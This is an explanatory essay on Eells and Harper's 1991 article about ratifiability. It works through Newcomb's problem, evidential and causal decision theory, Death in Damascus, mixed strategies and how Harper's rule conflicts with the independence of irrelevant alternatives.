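# Eells and Harper (1991) on ratifiability, game theory and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

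## The 1991 article and the debate it joined

The philosophers Ellery Eells and William Harper published "Ratifiability, Game Theory, and the Principle of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives" in 1991, in volume 69 of the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. The article is in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes a choice rational. It concerns ratifiable options, roughly those that still look best once you suppose you have chosen them. Such options have a close counterpart in game theory, where strategies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the others. Eells and Harper examined what this connection means for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option chosen from a set should still be choosable when other options are removed.

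The article's text was not available for this account, which relies on work that Eells and Harper published separately and on Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988). Armendt reports an example and a verdict from joint work that he cites as Eells and Harper (1987). That work may be an early version of the 1991 article, but the only evidence for this is that the authors and the subject fit.

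The partnership is a little surprising, because Harper had helped to found causal decision theory, while Eells was the most thorough defender of its rival, evidential decision theory. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility

Robert Nozick brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. You may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one, which holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already decided what goes into the opaque box. It holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that you would take both. You know all of this when you choose.

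| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory is the view that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. It ranks an act A by the formula

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × u(A & S),

where the sum runs over the possible states S, P(S|A) is the probability of the state given that you perform the act, and u is the utility of the outcome. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act you perform, and let utility go by dollars. Then

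V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

One box scores far higher on this formula, and it would still score higher with any predictor that is more than 50.05% reliable.

Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected results, holding fixed your beliefs about what the act cannot influence. Its formula is

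U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K),

where each K is a state that your act does nothing to bring about. The forecast is such a state, because it lies in the past. Let p be your present probability that the predictor forecast one box. Then

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the probability p that the opaque box contains the million. The predictor's 99% reliability affects the calculation only through p. If you are 90% sure that you will take one box, p should be about 0.89, and if you are 90% sure that you will take both, it should be about 0.11. This difference doesn't change what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. But in problems where neither act is better in every state, a shift in p can reverse the recommendation, and ratifiability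 starts to matter.

The causal formula agrees here with a much older kind of argument, from dominance. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells carefully states the principle: if you must do A or B, your act has no causal effect on which of two states obtains, and you are better off doing A in either state, then do A. The condition about causation is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks the fact that studying affects whether he passes. The choice of boxes has no such effect on what is in them, so taking both is the better act.

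Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, makes the case for the dominant act more vivid with smaller stakes. Box M always contains $10 more than box L. If a 90% reliable predictor forecast that L would be chosen, L holds $100 and M holds $110. If the forecast was M, L holds nothing and M holds $10. The evidential value of taking L is therefore $90, and that of taking M is $20. An evidential decision theorist is playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see into both boxes and begs for M. The evidentialist takes L. The evidentialist would even pay $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from revealing the contents, because anyone who knew them would choose M, and $90 minus $60 is still more than $20. Gallow doubts that a rational agent would behave like this.

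Defenders of one-boxing reply that people who take one box tend to leave richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that anyone who found the million would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Neither argument has persuaded everyone, but Eells and Harper both held that you should take both boxes. They disagreed about whether a theory of rational choice needs causal notions to explain why.

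The disagreement also arises without miraculous predictors, as when two prisoners in separate cells know that they think alike. If both confess, they serve four years each, and if both keep silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, yet each prisoner's silence is good evidence of the other's silence. Allan Gibbard and Harper pointed out in 1978 that this twin version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player.

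Gibbard and Harper's "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" made causal decision theory public. Its central idea came from Robert Stalnaker, who proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that outcomes be weighted by the probability of the conditional *if I were to do A, then S would obtain*, rather than by the probability of S conditional on A. In Newcomb's problem, your choice cannot affect the earlier forecast, so "if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one box" and "if I were to take both boxes, the forecast would have been one box" are each exactly as probable as a one-box forecast. Gibbard and Harper used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in getting what the agent wants, and argued that only U is genuine expected utility. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later reached the same recommendations without conditionals, by building the causal facts into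 the states K.

### Eells's defence of evidential decision theory

Eells accepted the causal theorists' verdict but denied that it counted against the evidential formula. He thought one-boxers had put the wrong probabilities into the formula.

1. A rational agent's choice is a product of beliefs, desires and deliberation alone, and the agent knows this.
2. The agent also knows what those beliefs and desires are. Call a full description of them R.
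3. The choice and the forecast are correlated because they have a common cause, and that cause affects the choice by way of R.
4. So once the agent takes R into account, the choice adds no evidence about the forecast. The probability of a one-box forecast is the same given R and either choice.
5. With the same probabilities in both rows of the table, the evidential formula puts both boxes $1,000 ahead.

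The inference to the fourth step is common in everyday reasoning. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the weather by looking at the dial. Philosophers say that knowledge of the cause "screens off" the sign. Suppose that the agent, having reflected on R, gives a one-box forecast a probability of 0.3. That probability is now the same for either act, so V is 300,000 for taking one box and 301,000 for taking both. The argument is called the "tickle defence" after the introspected condition, the tickle, that does the screening off. If it works, the evidential theorist gets the causal answer without putting any causal relation into the formula.

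One gap is that screening off by R covers the agent's *choice*, but people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. Bas van Fraassen suggested a twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which each prisoner thinks that such slips are possible and that his own are correlated with the other's. Self-knowledge cannot remove that correlation, since the slips do not come from beliefs and desires, and the evidential formula can again favour silence. Eells and Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that standards of rational decision have little point for an agent who thinks his act will match the other prisoner's however he deliberates. Armendt grants this for the extreme case. But slips can be less strongly correlated and still leave plenty for deliberation to settle, and the evidential theory may then go wrong in a problem to which it ought to apply. This seems right, since Eells needs to show more than that some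 of the awkward cases are not real decisions.

Other critics challenged the assumption of self-knowledge. Lewis and, much later, John Pollock objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not choose on the basis of them, and that a theory of rational choice should give such agents good advice too. Paul Horwich added that even an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choice. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, her choice can still give her evidence about the forecast.

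In papers of 1984, Eells answered that the agent could acquire this self-knowledge gradually. As Sobel (1986) describes the procedure in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, the agent calculates the evidential value of each act and begins to lean towards one of them. This inclination is new evidence, so she updates on it, recalculates and adjusts the inclination, and continues until nothing changes. She need not start with a complete view of her own psychology, because she learns what she needs by watching herself deliberate. Eells held that once her inclination was steady, her acts would no longer be evidence for anything she believed they did not influence.

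Sobel was willing to grant all of that, but argued that the defence still fails. In his counterexample, you are at a cinema and would like some popcorn, but are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You are also nearly sure that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly for you to notice consciously, if and only if there is some for sale, and that you will go to the lobby only if the flash prompts you. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn, but does not cause there to be any. Sobel ranks the outcomes without numbers. For illustration, suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, and that staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. Your probability that there is popcorn is 0.05, rising to 0.95 if you go and falling to 0.02 if you stay.

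| | Evidential value V | Causal utility U |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 | −9 |
| Stay | −0.04 | −0.1 |

The sensible thing is to stay in one's seat. But an agent who deliberates in Eells's way is immediately inclined to go, takes this as a sign that there is popcorn, and becomes more inclined to go. Eventually she is almost certain both that she will go and that there is popcorn. By then her act may well give her no further evidence either way, which is the independence Eells promised, but she has reached it at the wrong probabilities. In Newcomb's problem the wrong probabilities would do no harm, because taking both boxes is better whatever the probabilities are. Sobel argues that the tickle defence drew its plausibility from cases with a dominant act.

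Harper (1993) reports in *Dynamic Deliberation* that Skyrms raised a related objection. Skyrms argued that deliberation driven by the evidential formula has counterintuitive features of its own, and that these undercut the attempts by Eells and Richard Jeffrey to show that the evidential theory reliably agrees with the causal one.

Simon Huttegger rebuilt the project in 2023 with Skyrms's model of deliberation, while noting that evidential and causal decision theory may still diverge if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) replies that even this version needs further, questionable assumptions, especially in cases where, unlike in Newcomb's problem, no choice is stable. Fusco approaches the two theories from the causal side, arguing in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that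 an agent's probabilities for conditionals about her own acts collapse into evidential probabilities once she updates on the act. Causal decision theory remains the majority view among those who distinguish the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but Newcomb's problem has no agreed solution.

### Why both sides took up ratifiability

Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* was the standard statement of evidential decision theory, added ratifiability to its second edition in 1983. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual choice, and says the book's system came from a wish to avoid causally loaded concepts when handling acts and states that are not independent. Ratifiability seemed to allow two-boxing without those concepts. If you have decided on one box, your decision has already given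 you whatever evidence there is about the forecast, and relative to that evidence taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. Taking both also looks better if you have decided on both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. This would appeal to someone in Eells's position, because the supposed decision replaces the introspection in the tickle defence and requires less self-knowledge.

Harper came to the idea from a difficulty inside causal decision theory. Gibbard and Harper's paper describes a man who must spend midnight in Damascus or Aleppo and knows that Death is good at predicting where he will be. Settling on either city gives him evidence that he should have picked the other. A causal theorist cannot dismiss that evidence, because it bears on what each journey would cause. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, traces the impression that causal theorists must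 ignore what their own inclinations indicate to Newcomb's problem. Leaving out such information seems harmless only in that problem, where dominance makes it irrelevant. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986), Harper took the Damascus problem to games, where a player may leave the choice to a chance device. Game theorists already accept the chances involved, so causal decision theory could use them without the "spooky" apparatus its critics disliked.

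By then Eells and Harper had also argued with each other. In a 1985 paper, Eells described a problem in which causal decision theory recommends an unratifiable option although a ratifiable one is available. He thought the ratifiable option was correct and considered adding a ratifiability test to the causal theory, but chose instead to take account of the evidence that deliberation produces. In published comments, Harper agreed about the correct option but defended the test. According to Armendt, in their joint work of 1987 they replaced Eells's case with a simpler one that has three options, only one of them ratifiable, and faulted causal decision theory for sometimes recommending one of the other two.

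## Ratifiable choice and equilibrium in games

Jeffrey advised choosing for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern's 2018 *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). His more exact 1983 definition says that a decision to perform an act is ratifiable if the act has the highest expected desirability by the probabilities you think you would have once you had finally decided on it. The definition separates deciding on an act from performing it. You evaluate the performance using the decision as evidence, which is why one-boxing is not ratifiable in Newcomb's problem.

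The separation is hard to maintain inside evidential decision theory. To evaluate B after a decision for A, the evidential formula uses the probabilities of the states given that you decide on A but do B. If you are certain to carry out your decision, that combination has probability zero, and Skyrms points out that the probabilities conditional on it are undefined. If you might slip, the slips may be evidence about the states, as they are for van Fraassen's prisoners. Jeffrey stated ratifiability informally. Shin (1991) formalized it in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* and found that evidential and causal theory coincide under certain restrictions on belief.

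Harper avoided the difficulty by making the comparison causal. On his definition,

A is ratifiable if and only if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(A′) for every alternative A′,

where U_A(A′) = Σ P(B|A) × u(A′, B).

The states B are things your choice does not affect, such as the other player's strategies in a game. The probabilities are conditional on A even when you are evaluating A′. Supposing that you choose A may change your opinion about what the other player is doing, but you then hold that opinion fixed while you compare your options. Harper calls the first step backtracking, because you reason from your act to what must already be the case, and he insists that the second step must not backtrack.

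A game from his 1986 paper shows the difference. You choose a row and your opponent chooses a column, neither seeing the other's choice. Your payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| A2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Suppose you are sure that your opponent will make a best response to whatever you choose. The best response to A1 is B1, and the best response to A2 is B2. The evidential value of A1 is therefore 3 and that of A2 is 2, so evidential theory recommends A1. But A1 is unratifiable, because if you suppose that you will choose it, you expect B1, against which A2 would give you 10 instead of 3. A2 is ratifiable, because if you suppose that you will choose it, you expect B2, against which A2 gives you 2 and A1 nothing. The game's only Nash equilibrium is (A2, B2).

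Harper argues that even if you are certain that only (A1, B1) or (A2, B2) can happen, you can't choose between them, so you can't simply take the one that pays you 3. Your opponent moves independently, so switching rows would not change the column. Harper thought this game in some ways more interesting than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, confessing is the best response to everything and the expectation of a best response makes the two theories agree, whereas in this game the same expectation leads evidential theory away from the equilibrium.

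### Harper's rule

Harper recommended that you choose, from among your ratifiable options, one with the highest unconditional causal utility. If there are any ratifiable options, this excludes an unratifiable one even if it has the highest causal utility of all. Harper's reason was that committing yourself to an unratifiable option gives you evidence that the commitment is irrational. If no option is ratifiable, his rule gives no recommendation. He called such cases "genuinely pathological" and was not troubled that his rule didn't resolve them.

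The second half of the rule matters when several options are ratifiable. Skyrms imagines a nice demon who has predicted which of two acts you will choose. If the prediction was right, you get 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, and if it was wrong, you get nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, but unconditional causal utility favours the first whenever you are more than two-thirds sure that the demon predicted it.

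Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that these probabilities are out of date by the time you have decided, because they omit the evidence that the decision itself provides. He thinks you should choose the second act. His advice seems right for someone who can decide before forming any opinion about what she will do. It is less convincing for someone with independent reason to think that the demon predicted the first act, since she would probably get nothing from the second.

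Skyrms uses the same demon to show how far ratifiability makes the two theories agree. He proves that the act you choose has the highest causal utility when you choose it, provided that it stayed ratifiable through the last stretch of deliberation and that your probabilities for the states given each act changed continuously. Even then, evidential value may differ from causal utility. If the demon is infallible, the second act has an evidential value of 2 throughout deliberation, and the first has a value of 1. But an agent who has settled on the first act is sure that the demon predicted it, so the second act then has a causal utility of zero.

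### From ratifiability to Nash equilibrium

Ratifiability depends on one player's beliefs, while Nash equilibrium depends on what all the players do. To connect them, Harper adapts an argument from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. For a two-player game, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Neither player's choice has any effect on the other's.
2. The game has a rational solution, and each player expects the other to work it out.
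3. So if you suppose that strategy X is your part of the solution, you should expect the other player to make a best response to X.
4. You should adopt X only if it is ratifiable given that expectation.

Suppose strategy X is ratifiable. You may be unsure which best response to X the other player will make, but a mixture of best responses is itself a best response. Call the mixture you expect Y. Then Y is a best response to X, and X is a best response to Y because it is ratifiable, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if X and Y form an equilibrium, expecting Y is enough to ratify X. Harper's precise result is that, where the players have only the payoff table to go on, the ratifiable strategies are those that belong to some equilibrium. He credits this result to a separate paper he published in 1991, the year of his article with Eells, so it is good evidence of how he understood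 the link between ratifiability and equilibrium at the time, though not of the article's wording.

Edward McClennen objected to the second premise, and Gibbard (1992) reports and answers his objection in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. McClennen argued that if I may assume my opponent has foreseen whatever I decide, I may as well act as though I were moving first and he were watching. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, both would then drive straight and crash. McClennen concluded that the assumption must be untenable.

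Gibbard replies that the objection confuses two conditionals. Suppose you have won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by giving the correct total. If you trust your arithmetic, you can accept "if I am going to answer $130, then $130 is right" before doing the sum, but that would be a silly reason to answer $130. Similarly, you can accept "if I am going to drive on, he expects me to" without accepting "if I were to drive on, he would have expected it". Only the second would be a reason for driving on. The sound requirement is that an option X do at least as well against the best response to X as any alternative does against that same response. The reckless rule instead evaluates each alternative against the best response to that alternative, and in Harper's game it selects A1, by 3 to 2, just as evidential theory does.

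Even if Gibbard is right, two players can each make a ratifiable choice without reaching an equilibrium. Suppose that both players get 1 if each picks the first of two acts, 2 if each picks the second, and nothing if they differ. Each act is ratifiable for each player, given a suitable expectation about the other. One player may therefore settle on the first act and the other on the second, and these choices are not in equilibrium even though both are ratifiable. To reach an equilibrium, the players also need to expect the same solution.

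Skyrms shows how shared beliefs help, using an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Suppose a player is about to receive some private information and knows that she will then choose whatever is best given it. She also knows how she would break a tie. If two possible messages would each lead her to do A, then A is best given either message, and so it is best given that one of them arrives. Learning that she will do A would tell her just that one of these messages arrives, so A is ratifiable. When every player is in this position, none of them would want to change her act if she were told privately what it will be. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is an example, because each driver does best to obey the signal if the others obey theirs. The arrangement is a Nash equilibrium if the players also have the same probabilities and already know what they will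 do.

Skyrms warns that this argument assumes stronger self-knowledge than it appears to. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with such self-knowledge must already give one-boxing a probability of zero.

His own model of deliberation reaches equilibrium differently. Each player begins with probabilities for her own acts and raises only the probabilities of acts that look better than her present state of indecision. She then works out how the others will adjust, and repeats the process. If the starting probabilities and the rules of adjustment are common knowledge, the players stop revising their probabilities exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium.

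Harper doubted that this always finds the right equilibrium. In one of his examples, player 1 can end the game with A or continue with L or R. If player 1 continues, player 2 replies with l or r without seeing whether player 1 chose L or R.

| | Player 2 replies r | Player 2 replies l |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| L | −2, 0 | 3, 1 |
| R | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

The pair (A, r) is a Nash equilibrium, but Harper argues that A is unratifiable once we take the order of moves into account. R would be a mistake for player 1, because the best response to it leaves her with −1 when she could have had 1. So if player 2 gets to move, he should infer that she played L and reply with l. Player 1 would then get 3 by playing L, so she should not choose A. Yet if the players start by giving their acts equal probabilities, Skyrms's process leads player 1 to A. Harper concludes that the model needs an account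 of which starting points are reasonable.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's traveller has no ratifiable act unless he can leave the choice to chance. In his 1986 paper, Harper treats the problem as a game against Death, with a utility of −100 for meeting him and 0 for a reprieve.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

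Death predicts your choice before you make it and is nearly always right. Whichever city you decide on, the other looks better by almost 100. In Skyrms's model, you might start with a 0.6 probability of staying in Damascus. That makes you think Death is more likely to be there, so you shift back towards Aleppo and settle at a probability of 0.5.

Harper adds the option of tossing a fair coin, and assumes that Death can predict that you will toss it but not how it will land. If you then think Death is equally likely to be in either city, staying, going and tossing are all worth −50, and tossing the coin is ratifiable. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a paper on the foundations of game theory, describes a similar defence of mixed equilibria by Joyce and Gibbard. In their example, a player who wants to match an opponent's coin cannot ratify "heads" if the opponent can foresee it, but can ratify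 a toss.

Now add 5 to both outcomes of staying, perhaps because your mother lives in Damascus. Evidential theory breaks the tie in favour of staying, at about −95 against −100. Harper says that deliberation still comes to rest at one half, and that the even mixture is still best. Let q be your probability that Death is in Damascus. Then

U(stay) = −95q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 100q

U(go) = −100(1 − q) = 100q − 100.

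Staying and going have equal value when q = 105/200 = 0.525. At q = 0.5, staying is worth −45 and going −50, so you would still lean towards staying. If your beliefs about Death follow your own inclination, as they do when his predictions are nearly perfect, you settle at about 0.525, so Harper's figure for deliberation is a slip.

His figure for the equilibrium is correct. In equilibrium, your mixture must leave Death indifferent between the two cities, and only an even mixture does that. It also guarantees you an expected payoff of −47.5 wherever he goes. The 0.525 is the equilibrium probability that Death goes to Damascus, which leaves you indifferent between the cities. Which mixture you can ratify therefore depends on how you expect Death to respond to it.

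| Your probability of staying | Expected response | Probability that Death is in Damascus | Stay | Go | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Matches your mixture | 0.5 | −45 | −50 | No |
| 0.525 | Matches your mixture | 0.525 | −47.5 | −47.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Best response | 0.525 | −47.5 | −47.5 | Yes |
| 0.525 | Best response | 1 | −95 | 0 | No |

In the third row, both cities are best responses for Death against an even mixture, so best-response reasoning permits any value of q, but only 0.525 ratifies the mixture. In the last row, you slightly favour Damascus, so Death is certain to go there. Ratifiability agrees with equilibrium here if you expect Death to play a best response to your mixture, but not if you expect Death to copy it. In Weirich's version of the problem, the agent's even mixture is similarly in equilibrium with a predictor who favours one city with probability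 5/9.

With other payoffs, matching beliefs can lead to an equilibrium. Reed Richter described two partners who expect to choose alike. They get 10 each if both take the first option, lose 1,000 each if both take the second, and get 100 each if they differ. Richter thought that you should plainly take the first option, and he objected that causal theory makes this choice unstable. If you expect your partner to take the first option, you would get 100 by taking the second. Harper replied with a mixture that gives the first option a probability of 0.9244. If your partner uses the same mixture, either option has an expected value of about 16.8 for you, compared with the 10 you would each get by following Richter's advice. Because the partners' payoffs are identical, the probability that makes you indifferent also makes your partner indifferent, so the mixture is an equilibrium too. It leaves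 a chance of about 0.6% that both of you lose 1,000.

### Can mixtures carry the weight?

Harper thought that needing mixed strategies is no more a defect in ratifiability than in the theory of zero-sum games, many of which have no equilibrium without them. Weirich objected that mixtures are sometimes unavailable, because the world is deterministic or because somebody heavily penalises randomising. He thought that rational choices still exist in such cases, and that a complete theory should identify them. Skyrms added that a demon might foresee how a coin used to randomise would land.

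Part of Harper's response was that you may not need a coin. A deliberator stuck at one half has in effect turned himself into a chance device, and if something forced him to act, he would carry out the even mixture. This answers the worry that you might not have a coin, but it doesn't help if Death can predict the result or punishes indecision. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that Death's sister is watching and will strike you down at once if you end up unsure what to do. Simply picking one of the cities then seems sensible, although neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz considers calling the case a dilemma in which every option is forbidden, or limiting the ratifiability requirement to problems that have an equilibrium, but is not sure what to say.

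Halpern proves that a ratifiable mixture always exists if randomising does not itself lower your payoff and is not evidence in its own right, so that your beliefs given a mixture are the weighted average of your beliefs given the acts in it. Either condition can fail. Suppose that a predictor hides $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he expects you to leave, but always uses the red box if he foresees that you will randomise. If you decide to randomise, you would do better to take the red box. If you decide on either box, you would do better to take the other. No option is ratifiable, even though randomising does not itself lower your payoff.

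Even a small penalty for randomising has the same effect. In the original Damascus problem, if tossing a coin lowers utility by 1, the toss is worth −51 once you have decided on it, while walking to either city is worth −50. Halpern thinks such penalties are ordinary, since randomising takes mental effort, and rejects Harper's description of these cases as pathological. Halpern's averaging condition is also the matching assumption from the Damascus table. With 5 added and an infallible Death, his theorem guarantees a ratifiable mixture of 0.525, which is not an equilibrium strategy.

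The cost matters so much because the player has no reason to prefer the mixed strategy to the pure strategies it combines. Gibbard calls a mixed equilibrium strategy "weakly self-ratifying", meaning that if you know you are adopting it, you will think it as good as any alternative, but no better. McClennen accepted the standard solution for zero-sum games but denied that expected-utility reasoning could support it.

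Harper had answered an earlier version of McClennen's argument by claiming that best-response reasoning can support commitment to weak equilibria of this kind. His treatment of Damascus suggests how. If you settle on staying with probability 0.6 in the original problem, you must expect Death in Damascus, which makes your mixture worth −60 and an even one −50. The even mixture is the only one that doesn't undermine itself in this way, which is a good reason not to settle on any other. But it gives someone who has already settled on the coin no reason to obey it, since she expects to do just as well by ignoring it.

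Gibbard suggests that players in a game may not have to randomise. Suppose that Jane will definitely do one of two things, and Dick, who knows that she is rational, cannot tell which because both acts are rational. It is enough for equilibrium that Dick has the right probabilities for Jane's act and she has the right ones for his. This fits the modified Damascus problem well. One half is then Death's uncertainty about you, and 0.525 is your uncertainty about Death, so the two figures need not match.

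The suggestion does not help when there is no second player. Gibbard imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless about that particular risk. Deciding to smoke is evidence that smoking would harm you, and deciding to abstain is evidence that you could have smoked safely. If a greater willingness to gamble is stronger evidence of the gene, choosing to smoke with some particular probability will be ratifiable, but only weakly. Gibbard leaves open whether any choice in that situation is ideally rational.

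## Why ratifiability conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Whether an option is ratifiable depends on what the alternatives are. The traveller in the Death example had no ratifiable option until he was allowed to toss a coin. Adding an option can also make an existing one unratifiable, even when the new option isn't worth choosing itself. Ratifiability then conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle of choice that seems obvious.

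### The independence principle

Gallow introduces the principle with a story that philosophers credit to Sidney Morgenbesser. A waiter offers a man steak or chicken, and the man chooses the steak. When the waiter mentions that there is also fish, the man says, "Oh, in that case, I'll have the chicken." He doesn't want the fish, so it is hard to see how the option of having it could give him a reason to switch.

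He violates the principle that an option chosen from a set should still be permissible to choose from any smaller set that contains it. He chooses chicken from the three dishes, so chicken should be permissible when there are only two, but by his own standards it isn't. Gallow states the equivalent requirement that adding an option cannot make an impermissible choice permissible.

The principle is weaker than it may seem. If the man had been equally happy with steak or chicken, and had insisted on chicken once he heard about the fish, he would not have violated it, because chicken was permissible all along. He would have violated a stronger principle, which requires every permissible option to remain permissible unless the new option is chosen instead.

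Economists use the same name for another condition, which Kenneth Arrow imposed on methods, such as voting rules, that combine many people's preferences into one ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, it requires the social comparison of any two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Suppose that five committee members each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins by 7 points to 6. If the two B supporters now move A above C, A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B. This scoring method therefore violates Arrow's condition, even though the options stay the same. Morgenbesser's diner violates the principle that applies to a single person's choices.

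Gallow also distinguishes another principle with the same name, from Abelard Podgorski. It says that your preference between X and Y should depend only on four utilities, those of X and Y on the supposition that you choose X and those of X and Y on the supposition that you choose Y. Harper's rule violates this principle even when there are only two options, because it uses your present probabilities to decide between ratifiable options. This violation is separate from any that arises when the set of options changes.

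### Skyrms's three shells

Harper discusses a problem from Skyrms in which you choose one of three shells and keep the money under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money according to which shell he expected you to take.

| | Predicts 1 | Predicts 2 | Predicts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

If you are going to take shell 2, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, so shell 2 holds $10 and shell 3 holds $100, and you would do better to switch. If you are going to take shell 3, it holds $20 and shell 2 holds $200, so you would again do better to switch. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, because if you are going to take it, the other shells are empty. So if you cannot randomise, Harper's rule, which ranks only the ratifiable options, selects shell 1, which has ten cents under it. But at least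 one of the other shells has a higher causal utility unless you are more than 99.86% sure that the predictor expected you to take shell 1.

Harper keeps all three shells in play. To test the independence principle, take shell 3 away and leave the rest of the problem alone, with a predictor who knows that only two shells are on offer. Shell 2 is now ratifiable, since if you are going to take it, it holds $10 and shell 1 holds nothing. Shell 1 is still ratifiable too, so causal utility has to decide between them. Let p be your probability that the predictor expected you to take shell 1. Then

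U(shell 1) = 0.10p

U(shell 2) = 10(1 − p),

and shell 2 comes out ahead unless p is above about 0.99. The table shows what happens if you start by giving each available prediction the same probability.

| Shells on offer | Causal utilities | Ratifiable | Harper's rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $0.05, $5 | 1 and 2 | Shell 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $0.03, $70, $40 | 1 only | Shell 1 |

If shell 3 is brought back, you switch from shell 2 to shell 1 and never take shell 3, which is exactly how the diner behaves. The result doesn't depend on the predictor knowing about the removal, because if he might still have predicted shell 3, shell 2 might hold $200 and would look even better.

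The conflict arises because Harper's rule applies the ratifiability test first and then ranks the remaining options by causal utility. Shell 2 ranks above shell 1 in both problems, but the test removes it only when shell 3 is available, because shell 3 beats it. Neither half of the rule would cause the conflict alone. If you could choose any ratifiable option, shell 1 would be permissible in both problems, as the principle requires. More generally, an option that no alternative beats in a large set cannot be beaten in a smaller one, provided that choosing it would give you the same evidence in both. Maximising causal utility alone also satisfies the principle as long as the probabilities of the predictions stay fixed, because the option with the most utility in a large set has the most in any smaller set that contains it.

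A different ranking wouldn't help much. Weirich's goes by what each option would pay once chosen, so shell 2 beats shell 1 by $10 to ten cents whatever you thought beforehand. But with three shells, the test still leaves only shell 1. Having no ranking would satisfy the principle, but it would allow you to take ten cents when you could ratify taking ten dollars. It would also violate the stronger principle, since shell 3 would make shell 2 impermissible without becoming permissible itself.

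### What mixtures change

Harper did not think that you should settle for ten cents. His answer was to randomise between shells 2 and 3. Let q be the probability that the predictor expected shell 2, and suppose that he otherwise expected shell 3. Then

U(shell 2) = 10q + 200(1 − q) = 200 − 190q

U(shell 3) = 100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q.

The two are equal when q = 2/3, and each is then worth about $73. So if your beliefs about the prediction match your own mixture, you can ratify taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. From equal starting probabilities, this mixture has a causal utility of $60, compared with three cents for shell 1, so Harper's rule picks the mixture. The mixture is not available once shell 3 is removed, so the independence principle does not apply to it and the conflict disappears.

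Weirich describes the ratifiable mixture as even because, as in the Damascus problem, he expects the predictor to make a best response to the mixture rather than match it. If the predictor expects shell 2 with probability 2/3, the even mixture is also worth about $73.

Harper adds that a deliberator needn't think of the mixture herself. If she deliberates in the way Skyrms describes, and starts out less than 99.86% sure that the predictor expected shell 1, her deliberation will lead her to the mixture. This is reassuring if she can act on it. If she can't, she ends up undecided between two shells that she can't ratify, and never moves towards choosing the one that she can.

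Weirich thinks that she should take shell 3. On his rule, a better alternative disqualifies an option only if it doesn't eventually lead back to that option. Shell 2 looks better once she has decided on shell 3, but shell 3 looks better once she has decided on shell 2, so shell 2 doesn't disqualify shell 3. All three shells remain eligible, and shell 3 pays the most when the predictor has foreseen the choice. This seems more sensible than taking ten cents, though it means taking $20 when she is nearly certain that $200 is under shell 2.

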